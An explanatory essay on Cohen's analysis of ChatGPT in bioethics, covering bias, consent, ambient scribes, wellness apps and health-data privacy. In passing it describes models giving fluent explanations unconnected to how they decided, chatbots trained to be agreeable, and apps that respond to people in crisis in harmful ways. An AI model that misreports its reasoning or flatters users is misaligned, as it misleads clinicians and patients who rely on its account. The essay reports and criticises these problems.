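# I. Glenn Cohen on what ChatGPT and large language models mean for bioethics

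## The 2023 article and its division between old and new issues

I. Glenn Cohen is a law professor at Harvard who works on health law and bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. He directs the law school's Petrie-Flom Center, which researches health policy, biotechnology and bioethics. In October 2023 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published his article *What Should ChatGPT Mean for Bioethics?*, about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Cohen (2023) argued that many of the ethical issues LLMs raise in medicine were familiar from older medical AI, and that a few were, in his word, "new-ish".

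The journal published the article as one of three lead pieces on generative AI, alongside 28 short replies known as open peer commentaries. In an editorial for the issue, *Generative-AI-Generated Challenges for Health Data Research*, Spector-Bagdady (2023) used Cohen's division to set out four more ways the new systems differ from the old.

### LLMs and earlier medical AI

Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program produces an answer by repeating this prediction. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, a 2023 review of uses in health care, attributes untruthful and biased answers to the difference between the goal of predicting text and the goal of helping someone safely.

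Earlier medical AI systems each did one job. In an interview for Harvard Law Today's *AI is transforming health care*, Cohen described a system that helps judge whether a lesion found during a colonoscopy is malignant, another that suggests a starting dose of hormones for an IVF patient, and an algorithm at Stanford's hospitals that estimates a patient's chance of dying in the next three to twelve months, so that a doctor knows to raise end-of-life planning. Each takes a known kind of input and gives a known kind of output, usually inside a clinic.

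An LLM has no such fixed place. Youssef, Stein and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Importance of Understanding Language in Large Language Models* that fluid conversation set it apart from conventional AI. Spector-Bagdady put more weight on who can use it. Older systems required programming skills, which kept most people out. Anyone who can type a question can use an LLM, including people who use it badly.

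OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Opportunities and risks of ChatGPT in medicine, science, and academic publishing*, Homolak (2023) described a model that had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had reportedly gained a million users within days. The journal invited Cohen to write about ChatGPT, and he posted a draft on 17 April 2023. In its abstract he remarked on the jump in performance from version 3 to version 4 and on how poorly people grasp exponential growth. According to Spector-Bagdady, by the time the issue appeared, Epic was piloting GPT-4 at three health systems. Epic is the health records company that serves the most acute care hospitals in the United States.

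### How Cohen sorts the issues

Cohen starts with the kind of AI that bioethicists already knew, built into devices, decision-support tools and data analytics, and asks which of its problems recur with ChatGPT. He identifies data ownership, consent for the use of data, unrepresentative data and bias, and privacy. He argues that these "less new" issues look somewhat different in the new setting, but that existing bioethical work on them is a strong place to start.

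The "new-ish" issues are informed consent and the right to know that one is dealing with an AI, medical deepfakes, environmental effects, and the risk that a few companies will control foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and that access to them will be unequal. The list also includes a potential benefit, the chance to spread medical knowledge and give patients more power.

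An issue belongs on this list if it matters much more for ChatGPT than for other forms of medical AI, even if the issue itself isn't new. Concentrated corporate power, for instance, is a familiar topic in medicine, but it matters little for an app that checks moles and a good deal for a model that thousands of products are built on. The test is sensible, but its results can change because importance depends on how people use a technology. An issue can therefore change lists without anyone having been wrong. In his later lecture slides, *AI in Medicine*, Cohen put "prompt privacy" (the privacy of what users type in) among the new-ish issues, though privacy had been among the familiar ones in 2023. He also added a question mark after patient empowerment.

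This sorting implies that bioethicists should reuse their existing work, focus new effort where the technology has changed the stakes, and be ready to revise their conclusions. Cohen closed the draft by calling any assessment at that moment very tentative. This is partly ordinary academic modesty, but it is also practical, because a list based on importance needs regular revision, and an author who expects to revise it will probably do so sooner.

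### Whose data, and with what consent

Data ownership is an example of an issue that is "familiar, but somewhat different". Earlier medical AI usually used data from patients' records, so the question was what a hospital owed those patients. ChatGPT's developers trained it on text, much of it from the internet, so everyone who wrote that text may also have a claim. According to BioEdge's *What will ChatGPT mean for bioethics?*, a news summary of the article, Cohen asks whether scientists, doctors and patients whose work or data went into the training should be acknowledged or paid.

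Cohen usually takes such questions in the order in which developers build a system. He starts with the source of the data, the consent it needs and how well it represents people. He ends, as he told Harvard Law Today, with whether the patients who supplied the data get any benefit when a working model spreads. This order suits a hospital algorithm but fits an LLM less well, because nobody can go back and ask the writers of several billion web pages for consent, and most of them never had a relationship with a clinic.

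The existing work is probably a strong starting point here, at least on the principles. In one of the commentaries, *“Large Language Models” Do Much More than Just Language*, Skorburg, Kupferschmidt and Taylor (2023) agreed that ethicists had robust frameworks which the hype tended to hide. They also warned that developers will keep pushing against patients' privacy and trust, because medical foundation models need large and varied collections of sensitive health data, which are much harder to get than web text. Having a framework doesn't mean that people apply it, though. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that most of them raised privacy and security, but only nine discussed getting consent to collect personal data.

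### Bias as a worked example

Bias is the best place to test the division, because the older literature on it is so good.

The simplest form of bias comes from missing data. An app that uses a photo to tell people whether a skin condition needs a dermatologist may work poorly for people with darker skin if its developers trained it mostly on light skin. Cohen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Medicine, Bias, and Ethics*, pointed out that testing for this is fairly easy but fixing it is harder, because the developer has to bring in communities that the data left out. In a passage from the 2023 article that BioEdge quotes, he wrote that as a white man in his forties he is extremely well represented in the main data sets, unlike Black women, Indigenous populations or people in rural areas. He made the same point in The Regulatory Review's *Examining the Evolving Landscape of Medical AI* (2025),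 where he contrasted himself with a Filipino-American woman living in rural Arkansas.

Even a perfectly representative data set can produce a biased system. The standard example, which Cohen also uses in the 2023 article, is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The developers wanted to predict who was sickest. Sickness is hard to measure, so they had the algorithm predict the cost of each patient's care instead, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. But because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted, even though it did not use race as a variable.

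Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, they took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, and the bias fell sharply.

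This is called label bias, in which the thing a system predicts (its label) means something different for different groups. The case is very useful for teaching because the fault was traced to a specific choice. Someone chose cost as the target, other people found that choice, and the manufacturer could change it.

Cohen thinks people don't ask what the AI's bias should be compared with. Doctors and nurses show racial bias too, so the fair comparison is between care with the AI and care without it, though he grants that such comparisons are hard to carry out. In The Regulatory Review he wrote that he often ends his talks by telling the audience that medical AI makes errors, explains itself badly and is a little bit racist, and that the same is true of their physician. He wants to know which combination of the two does better. The comparison is a good corrective to demands for a flawless machine,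 but it needs a definite alternative. For a hospital algorithm, the alternative is the same hospital without the algorithm. For a person typing symptoms into ChatGPT, it could be a doctor next week, a search engine or nothing, and the verdict on the chatbot's bias will depend on which of these it is.

Much of the old method for finding the fault does not work with an LLM. An investigator cannot inspect a single medical target like cost, because the model was trained to predict the next token in all its training text. The training data are also largely undocumented. Spector-Bagdady called this an entirely intentional choice by the developers and pieced together some of what was known. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, drew on pages linked from Reddit, a forum whose US users are mostly young men. OpenAI also paid workers in Kenya under $2 an hour to remove foul material by keyword, which may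 also have removed the speech of marginalized groups who had reclaimed those words.

The way ChatGPT presents information adds another problem. A search engine returns a page of links, so the user can see that sources differ. ChatGPT gives one initial answer, which Cohen, quoted by BioEdge, said amounts to "a claim of a single truth". If that answer best suits well-represented patients, nothing on the screen shows this to other patients. Chatbots now often attach links, which helps a little, but the user still sees one smooth answer first. Developers also train these systems to be agreeable, which makes the answer easier to accept. Spector-Bagdady notes that Cohen called this a distinct danger of a good chatbot.

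Later studies have found this bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, found gender and racial biases across models and uses. In one study it covers, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death rates of 56.54% for white patients and 62.25% for Black patients. The model is old and the gap is under six points, so this is weak evidence about current systems. But *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of how LLMs attribute childhood obesity, still starts by citing evidence that leading commercial models reproduce demographic biases and sometimes amplify them.

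Bias belongs among the familiar issues as a topic, but several of the tools for dealing with it do not carry over to large language models. Cohen's division between old and new issues has no obvious place for such a problem.

### The environment and the race to dominate

Environmental effects are on the new-ish list because a foundation model takes a great deal of computing to train, and then more each time someone uses it. A program that reads one kind of scan is small, so bioethicists had rarely needed to think about how much electricity a diagnostic tool uses.

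Estimates of AI's emissions have since become large, though they are imprecise. Society and AI, a research and commentary site, cites an estimate by de Vries-Gao that AI systems may have caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, about as much as a city like New York emits in a year. The estimate covers all AI, so it doesn't show medicine's share. Bioethicists could use the site's observation that companies warn users on screen that a chatbot may make mistakes but don't disclose its environmental cost in the same place, though they could. Research on the ethics of medical LLMs rarely covers the subject. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, published in 2025, sorts 27 papers by their main issue, and none of the categories it reports is about energy or emissions.

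Cohen treats competition separately from both lists, as something that affects all the issues at once. He warns that two races, one between large companies and one between the United States and rivals such as China, could push ethics aside. Developers who stop to document data or test for bias lose time to competitors who don't, so even those who care about these things have a reason to skip them.

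There is decent evidence for companies. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* judged that US firms' rush to compete would probably hold back efforts to agree on ethics and standards, which had already stalled. Undocumented training data are one example, which Spector-Bagdady linked directly to the race to release the first models. Another commentary, Nagappan's *Moving from Models to Responsible AI as a Moat* (2023), was more hopeful and suggested that responsible deployment could become a competitive advantage. That would require buyers who can identify responsible products and will pay more for them. Cohen's later remarks point the other way. When The Regulatory Review asked what worried him most, he put incentives first, because what gets built depends on what gets paid for.

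China's rules on generative AI complicate the idea of a race between countries. They took effect on 15 August 2023, between Cohen's draft and the published article. *A Red Flag?*, a note in a Harvard law journal, interprets them as a deliberate slowdown, chosen mainly for internal political reasons, that might ease an international race to the bottom. China later issued trial measures on the ethics management of AI technology, with a final version in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. A government can evidently compete in AI and regulate it at the same time, which weakens any simple claim, like those made in the United States, that rivalry with China leaves no room for rules. But this doesn't show that China's rules protect patients, and a government that regulates for political control may care little about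 the issues on Cohen's lists.

### Objections from the commentaries

Skorburg and colleagues accepted Cohen's division between old and new issues but objected that he had applied it mainly to the chatbot. They compared this to judging the Ford Model T by its seats and steering wheel when the car was about to change where people lived.

Skorburg and colleagues base their case on how the technology works. LLMs use a design called the transformer, which operates on lists of numbers. Words, image pixels and sound samples can all be turned into such lists. The design assumes little about the kind of data it receives, so developers can extend it from text to scans, audio and video without starting again. Models that handle several kinds of data are called multimodal. Older medical AI might classify a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but it could not go beyond the labels in its training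 data. A general medical model could take the X-ray together with the patient's records and lab results, and a doctor could ask it whether the white spots were likely to be abscesses. Skorburg and colleagues also expected agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They admitted that the agents of 2023 were limited, and they called one of their examples, an assistant that watches live video of an operation and points out missed steps, highly optimistic.

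They were right about the direction of the technology. The leading models of late 2026 work with images as well as text and act as agents on long tasks, alone or in teams.

Cohen's new-ish issues all concern what people learn from a model, who controls it, or what it takes to run it, rather than actions the model takes. An agent that orders a test or changes a prescription raises questions about permission and supervision that a chatbot's answer does not, but Cohen had little reason to address them in an article centered on ChatGPT.

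Some of the new-ish issues that Skorburg and colleagues proposed have held up better than others. They worried about a loop in which models learn from the output of other models, so that errors build up and rare cases disappear. The general decline this implied has not happened. Developers have trained on a lot of machine-generated data, and the models have kept getting better. The narrower worry about rare cases is harder to dismiss, because a system can improve on average while getting worse for a particular group of patients. They also described an "illusion of explanation", in which a clinician asks a model why it chose a treatment and gets a fluent reply that may have no connection to how the model reached its choice. This concern looks stronger now than in 2023, because a doctor can check a chatbot's single answer against a textbook but will be tempted to rely on an agent's own account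 when reviewing forty steps it took.

Another commentary in the issue argued that ChatGPT's general design changes even the familiar problems. Investigators could find the cost variable in the hospital algorithm, but finding and correcting the source of a bias is far more complex in a model with billions of parameters, built for every purpose. This is the most serious objection to calling bias "less new", and the even more general models of 2026 have mostly borne it out. But the well-documented failures still come from older kinds of system. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) chose three thoroughly documented cases of medical AI going wrong: a sepsis predictor, an oncology system and the same cost-based algorithm. LLMs may not have been in hospitals long enough to provide such cases, or their failures may be harder to identify.

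Testers can still detect bias in an LLM, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. A tester can give a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's race, and compare the answers without knowing anything about the parameters. Cohen has long recommended this kind of audit for finished systems, because even carefully designed ones can turn out biased. With an LLM, though, testers can no longer trace the bias they detect to the one decision that caused it.

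The same commentary criticized Cohen for leaving out explainability, responsibility and accountability, though it noted that he had not claimed to be exhaustive. The criticism is a little harsh on explainability, since Skorburg and colleagues credit him with warning that a model's explanations may be hallucinations, or confident inventions. Still, explainability and accountability both deserved more room. In *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, each is the leading concern in four of the 27 papers, compared with three for privacy, which Cohen did list.

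Cohen has written about accountability elsewhere. With W. Nicholson Price II, another law professor, he proposed making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, if they can get the information they need to monitor the AI. If a developer keeps that information secret, liability would move to the developer, as he explained to The Regulatory Review. The proposal suits earlier medical AI and would work for an LLM that a hospital buys and installs, but it doesn't cover a patient who asks a chatbot at home with no hospital involved.

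## A patient answered by a machine: consent, disclosure and deepfakes

A patient who writes to a clinic or a support app may get a warm, well-organized reply drafted by an LLM. Koko, an online emotional support service, tried a version of this by giving people AI suggestions to help them write supportive replies faster. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2023), Koko's founder said the trial was exempt from informed consent law. He argued that everyone had agreed to use the service, there was no deception, the company collected no identifying information, and this was a product feature, not a university study.

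His defense combines three questions that should be separate: whether anyone must tell the patient that a machine wrote the reply, whether the patient must agree to it, and what happens if the clinic or company neither tells the patient nor gets their agreement. Agreeing to use a service is consent of a sort, but people can't agree to something they don't know about. A patient who thinks a person wrote the reply is mistaken, whatever the terms of use say.

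### What consent law asks of a doctor

Before ChatGPT existed, Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery and explains the risks properly, but doesn't mention that an AI system suggested the operation. Cohen concluded that US law generally doesn't require the doctor to tell him.

US states are split about evenly between requiring doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor customarily would and requiring them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant when deciding. Under either standard, courts mostly look at whether the doctor disclosed the risks and benefits of the treatment and its alternatives. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and no court expects them to recite all this. If the AI is one more input of that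 kind, a doctor doesn't have to mention it.

Cohen then looked for analogies that might help the patient. The best is "ghost surgery", in which someone other than the agreed surgeon operates. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a 1983 New Jersey case, a patient said he had asked for Dr. Pirozzi, but two colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The court held that the patient could sue. The analogy has some force if software completely replaces the doctor's judgment, but it weakens as the software's output becomes one of several things the doctor considers.

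An AI system's opacity matters less to disclosure than one might expect. A doctor who chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball would surely have to tell the patient, because she has no reason to think the ball works. Doctors prescribe aspirin without telling patients that they can't explain how it works, because they have good reason to think it does. Cohen argued that a well-tested AI system is more like aspirin.

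This leaves a few situations in which a duty to disclose is easier to defend, such as when the patient asks about AI and gets a false answer, when the system in effect makes the decision, when the hospital adopted it to save money at the patient's expense, or when the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting it. Even then, some states limit consent law to surgery and other invasive procedures. A patient who sues must also show that an undisclosed risk came about and that knowing of it would have changed the decision. Most undisclosed uses of AI would therefore have no legal consequence. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still found the law uncertain and proposed building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together.

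If a nurse reads, corrects and sends the LLM's draft reply, the LLM looks like an input, but if the clinic sends the draft unread under a doctor's name, the case looks more like *Perna*. However, the ghost surgery cases concern what surgeons did to a patient's body, and a patient who got sound advice from an unread draft has no injury to sue over.

### Why a conversation is different

The 2020 article was about AI working in the background, whereas the right to know, which Cohen put on his list of new-ish issues in 2023, concerns people who interact with AI directly.

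The prostate patient knows his doctor is advising him, but lacks one fact about how she reached her advice. A patient reading a chatbot's message can mistakenly believe that a person wrote it. That mistake can affect what she reveals, how far she trusts the answer and whether she thinks a professional has taken responsibility for her case. Consent law offers little help when she has no treatment to accept or refuse, but the mistake can still affect her in these ways. The right to know is in this sense broader than informed consent, though it is less demanding because it requires only telling the patient a fact, not getting her permission.

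Members of the public seem to want this right. In *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 study of attitudes to medical AI, all the participants thought it very important to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and they overwhelmingly expected that patients would always be told. This partly fits Cohen's 2020 guess that patients would care most when the decision was important and AI played the main role in it.

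He also warned against inferring what the law should require directly from such surveys. The "reasonable patient" is partly a moral idea, so what actual patients want doesn't settle the question. What they want also depends on the rules, because people will find AI less remarkable if they know it is everywhere, and whether they know this depends partly on whether doctors have to mention it. Singling out one input for disclosure can also make it seem suspect. Cohen deliberately made a provocative comparison to special consent requirements for abortion, which are often meant to dissuade women from having one.

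This is a good argument against telling patients about every risk score in their files. It seems much weaker when a machine is answering the patient, because disclosure then takes one line and corrects a false belief that the clinic helped create.

### The machine that listens

With an ambient scribe, the patient talks to a human doctor while a device records the visit and an AI system drafts the note. Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025) reported a University of Pennsylvania study of 46 clinicians that linked scribes to a 20% reduction in time spent on electronic records during and after visits, and a 30% reduction in documentation after working hours.

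Cohen, Ritzman and Cahill responded to that study in *Ambient listening—legal and ethical issues*. According to Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, the response argues that a generic notice isn't enough. Patients should understand what the recording involves, how the hospital will use their data, and that they can refuse. The tool may be unsuitable for some visits, such as those in which a patient discusses violence by a partner.

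The law on consent is firmer for recording a conversation than for using AI to help recommend treatment. Cohen told Harvard Law Today that many jurisdictions require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording, and that those who record without consent may face criminal or civil penalties. A clinic may therefore need a patient's permission to record a routine visit, but not to use an algorithm in planning cancer treatment.

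The note can be wrong even when the patient has consented. Cohen gives the example of a doctor who says ".5 milligrams" and a tool that writes down five, which is ten times the dose. The tools can also invent text that nobody said. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported this, including invented medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings. A fifth of those who reported it said it was frequent. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, describes a subtler error, in which the system transcribes the words correctly but attributes them to the wrong speaker, so that a doctor's question is recorded as a fact the patient reported.

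The doctor is supposed to act as the safeguard by checking the draft before signing it. Cohen doubts this will work because of automation bias, people's tendency to stop catching or contesting a machine's errors as they get used to it. The review adds that doctors may also check a draft less closely when it sounds like something a colleague would write.

As with bias, Cohen compares the tool with ordinary practice, in which a tired doctor types while asking questions and can't make eye contact. Human scribes make mistakes too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits that found AI and human scribes produced notes of comparable quality for adult patients. But doctors using the AI spent more time working in the notes. The 47% figure counts staff who had noticed invented content, so it gives little indication of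 how many notes contained any or how many errors the same staff would have made by hand.

The tools also create more records. A lawsuit could turn up the recording, the AI's summary and the version the doctor signed, and these may differ. Cohen advises hospitals to treat the unsigned versions as drafts and to decide well before any lawsuit when to destroy them. This is sensible for a hospital but less obviously good for a patient with the wrong dose in her chart, since the recording may be the only proof of what the doctor said.

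Whether patients consent depends heavily on how much they are told. Lawrence and colleagues studied 18 clinicians and 103 patients of a New York health system. After a brief description of the scribe, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) did. About half said they would be more likely to censor themselves when talking about illegal activity, and 35% when talking about mental health. The sample was small and mostly college graduates, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But Lawrence and colleagues also cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics used standard notices such as signs or a verbal explanation.

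Both results can be true, because nearly everyone agrees when a clinic mentions the scribe in passing, but many fewer agree once they learn what it involves. One doctor in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit and confirming their consent in the room, which would at least give them time to think.

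### Wellness apps, where the user already knows

De Freitas and Cohen (2024), in *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps*, examined chatbots that offer emotional support with no clinician involved. These apps are in a regulatory "gray area". A company that says its app "may help reduce stress", but doesn't claim to treat depression, can generally avoid US regulators' review of medical devices. But some users bring mental health problems to the apps anyway, even in a crisis, and the apps sometimes respond in ways that raise the risk of harm.

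Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, described in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* how his group tested apps' responses to messages from people in crisis. At least one app offered a mental health resource when a message contained the word "suicide", but it wasn't prepared for "I want to cut myself". A keyword filter is a crude safeguard for a product sold on letting people talk in their own words.

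In a second joint paper, *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2025) named two dangers of attachment. One is ambiguous loss, which can arise when a company's update changes the companion's personality and the user grieves for something that is, in a way, still there. The other is dysfunctional dependence, in which people keep using an app even though it harms their mental health.

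De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that in one of his group's studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to a close human friend, and closer only to a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other belonging. He gave no sample sizes in the interview, and people who already use a companion app are not a typical group, so the results show that strong attachment occurs but not how common it is. He also reported that a short daily conversation with a companion reduced loneliness, at least temporarily.

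The right to know fits these cases poorly, because people who open an app to talk to an AI companion already know it is a machine. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, describes the worry that people treat chatbots as human even while aware that they are machines. A label reading "I am an AI" is still worth having, if only for confused users, but it won't do much to reduce dependence.

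De Freitas therefore asks for a different kind of disclosure, from companies to regulators. He would require app makers to explain how they prepare for rare but dangerous conversations, and to justify making a chatbot seem human, which strengthens users' attachment. He also thinks the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could already act against apps that use emotional manipulation to keep people talking. These measures look better than more warnings to users, because only the companies can see how often dangerous conversations occur and change how the app responds.

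### Letting an LLM take consent

So far this section has discussed telling patients about AI, but *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) considers using AI to inform patients about their procedures. In its example, Jane has discussed contraception with her doctor and wants a tubal ligation, a permanent sterilization. Instead of briefly discussing the risks with a junior doctor, she gets an app that she can question for weeks beforehand. A transcript goes into her records, and on the day of the operation her doctor briefly confirms the information and her decision.

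The case for using an app to take consent depends on how badly hospitals do it now. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynecology, nearly 90% of whom had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 73.3% had never been supervised while taking consent. Patients often sign on the morning of surgery. An app with unlimited time and the patient's full record could plausibly do better, and Allen and colleagues say that doctors might have a duty to use one if evidence shows that it does.

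They acknowledge that an LLM may state falsehoods fluently, that patients may click through it as they do through terms of use, and that it can't bear responsibility as a junior doctor partly can. To address the last point, they leave final responsibility with the treating doctor. That makes the time savings uncertain, because a surgeon who is answerable for a long transcript ought to read it.

Their own sample conversation shows another difficulty. Jane tells the app that she isn't sure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app reasonably replies that the decision is hers, then suggests that she discuss it thoroughly with her partner. A good doctor might have heard a hint of pressure and asked about it first. Under the proposal, unresolved concerns do go to the clinician, but someone first has to recognize that they are unresolved.

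Two years later Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, tested what the British public thought of the idea. They recruited 416 people and kept 376 after attention and comprehension checks. Each participant read about Robin, who needed gallbladder surgery, and saw the same consent conversation, which GPT-4 had written. Participants were randomly told that Robin had talked to the treating surgeon, a junior doctor or Consent-GPT. In every version the surgeon checked the paperwork. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100.

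| Who sought consent | Agreed that consent was valid | Agreed that the process was satisfactory | Median support for suing over a complication nobody had mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 81 |

Most people accepted the machine's version as valid consent, but far fewer were satisfied with it. They also rated their own doctors 8.36 out of 10 for trustworthy medical advice and a medically specialized AI 4.12. The comparison was imperfect because the human conversations lasted ten minutes on the morning of surgery, while Robin could use the app for two weeks. The extra time should have favored the app, which makes the gap in satisfaction more striking. However, the participants were imagining an operation, and their median age was 32.

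Since the words were identical, the gap came largely from who participants believed had said them. Allen and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people who didn't know the source often rated LLM answers to patients' questions as more empathetic than doctors' answers. Together, these findings give clinics an incentive not to disclose their use of LLMs, since patients may like the replies best when they don't know a machine wrote them. This is probably the strongest practical reason to require disclosure rather than leave it to each clinic's judgment.

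### Does telling patients protect them?

Cohen had already raised this doubt in 2020, when he ended his article by citing research that most patients don't understand the information they get in consent discussions, and that many who do understand it are reluctant to use it. Binkley and Pilkington (2023) published a commentary, *Informed Consent for Clinician-AI Collaboration and Patient Data Sharing*, in the same month as his ChatGPT article, and asked in their subtitle whether such consent is "Substantive, Illusory, or Both". In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) called on bioethicists to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties to do them good and treat them fairly. A hospital that tells patients about an unsafe tool may respect their choices, but it still hasn't met the other two duties.

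Cohen gives the example of a system that recommends breast cancer treatment from mammograms, but whose developers trained it on too few African American women. A doctor could warn African American patients that the advice may be less accurate for them. That respects their choice, but it also leaves them to deal with a problem they can't assess, and refusing the AI may leave them with something worse. Cohen saw some room for such warnings where the tool was still better than the alternative. He thought premarket review was a more plausible remedy for bias that neither doctor nor hospital could detect.

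Disclosure can still protect people indirectly. Cohen noted that having to disclose may change how doctors and hospitals behave, even if patients take in very little. A hospital that must describe its scribe's data practices has to find out what they are. In the New York study, many clinicians using the tool were unsure how it stored data.

Disclosure protects a patient directly only when she can act on it. A patient who hears about an AI scribe can ask the doctor to switch it off, and one who learns that an LLM wrote the clinic's reply can ask for a nurse to call. But a lonely person using a companion app at two in the morning may have nobody else to turn to.

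### Medical deepfakes

All these duties depend on a clinic or company being willing to obey them. A medical deepfake is AI-made material that passes as genuine medical content or as a real clinician. Its maker wants the patient to be wrong about the source, so a rule that requires a label won't deter them.

False images, videos and articles were a known danger before ChatGPT. According to BioEdge, Cohen worried in 2023 that people could now use AI to make others distrust medicine or believe false things about it. One convincing fake can do harm by creating a false belief, as when a patient stops taking a drug because a fabricated doctor advised it. Distrust can spread even among people who spot the fakes, if they begin to doubt genuine advice as well. LLMs contribute to both harms by making fluent medical prose easy to produce, so good writing no longer suggests that a trained person took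 care over it.

Cohen's later slides still list medical deepfakes, directly below the right to know. Both concern a patient who is mistaken about who is speaking, but the remedies have little in common. An honest clinic can tell patients when a machine is answering, but a forger won't, so patients need a way to confirm that a message came from their doctor, such as a secure portal or a phone number they already have. Platforms also have to remove impersonations quickly. Some of the burden then falls on genuine clinicians to prove their identity.

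## A patient who gives medical records to a chatbot: privacy, access and company power

Patients who give their medical records to a chatbot make that choice themselves, often with little idea of the consequences, whereas a clinic that uses an LLM to answer patients decides how much to tell them about it. For example, a woman with a puzzling blood test and a six-week wait for an appointment might download ten years of records from her local hospital and give them to ChatGPT.

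OpenAI invites the patient to share her medical records. It launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for a small group of users from a waitlist, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). In July it began opening a revised version to adults across the United States. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

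### Where the legal protection stops

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits what a hospital can do with a patient's records. Its protection depends on who holds the data. It binds health care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. It doesn't bind the patient, who can do what she likes with her own copy, and it generally doesn't bind a consumer chatbot company that gets the copy from her.

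The 21st Century Cures Act has made this transfer much easier. It gives patients the right to move their electronic records into outside apps, and OpenAI's partner b.well relies on that right to pull them into ChatGPT, according to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*. OpenAI tells users on its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, that it doesn't offer a Business Associate Agreement for the feature. Under such an agreement, a company handling records for a hospital takes on HIPAA duties. OpenAI's separate products for hospitals and clinicians support HIPAA compliance, so HIPAA could protect a blood test in a hospital's version of ChatGPT but not the same test in the patient's.

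Hospitals can lose the protection too. Cohen told The Regulatory Review that a hospital should give its clinicians a closed version of the chatbot that doesn't send their queries back to OpenAI. If that version is too cumbersome, he added, clinicians will start using their phones.

Some law still applies once OpenAI has the woman's records. In a 2026 interview with Harvard Law Today, Cohen mentioned contract law, fraud law and some state privacy laws. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that laws in Washington and Nevada may cover some of the data it collects. Beyond that, the woman depends mostly on the company's own terms. Cohen warned that companies can change their terms, and that some, such as the genetic testing company 23andMe, have tried to apply changes retroactively.

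### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI's promises about training show how quickly this can happen. On an early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company said it would not train its models on health chats, files or memories. In July it promised not to train them on connected records or conversations using those records, whatever the user's settings. The privacy notice of 19 November still rules out training on the synced records. But OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the records, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Seugling (2026) reported in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a December newsletter for clinicians, that the relevant setting is on by default for personal accounts.

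A medical record is hard to separate from a conversation about it. If the woman asks how her kidney function has changed since 2016, a good answer will include her test results. OpenAI's July promise about advertising covered conversations as well as synced data, but the November notice mentions only the synced data.

The woman in this example may have even less protection, because she downloaded a file instead of connecting her hospital account. OpenAI's remaining promise covers data synced through connected accounts, so a file attached to an ordinary chat appears to fall under the general training setting instead.

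The default for using the records has also loosened. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using them. The help page now lists the default as "Allow low-risk actions", which is two steps more permissive than "Always ask". If the woman disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data already in her conversations stays there until she deletes them.

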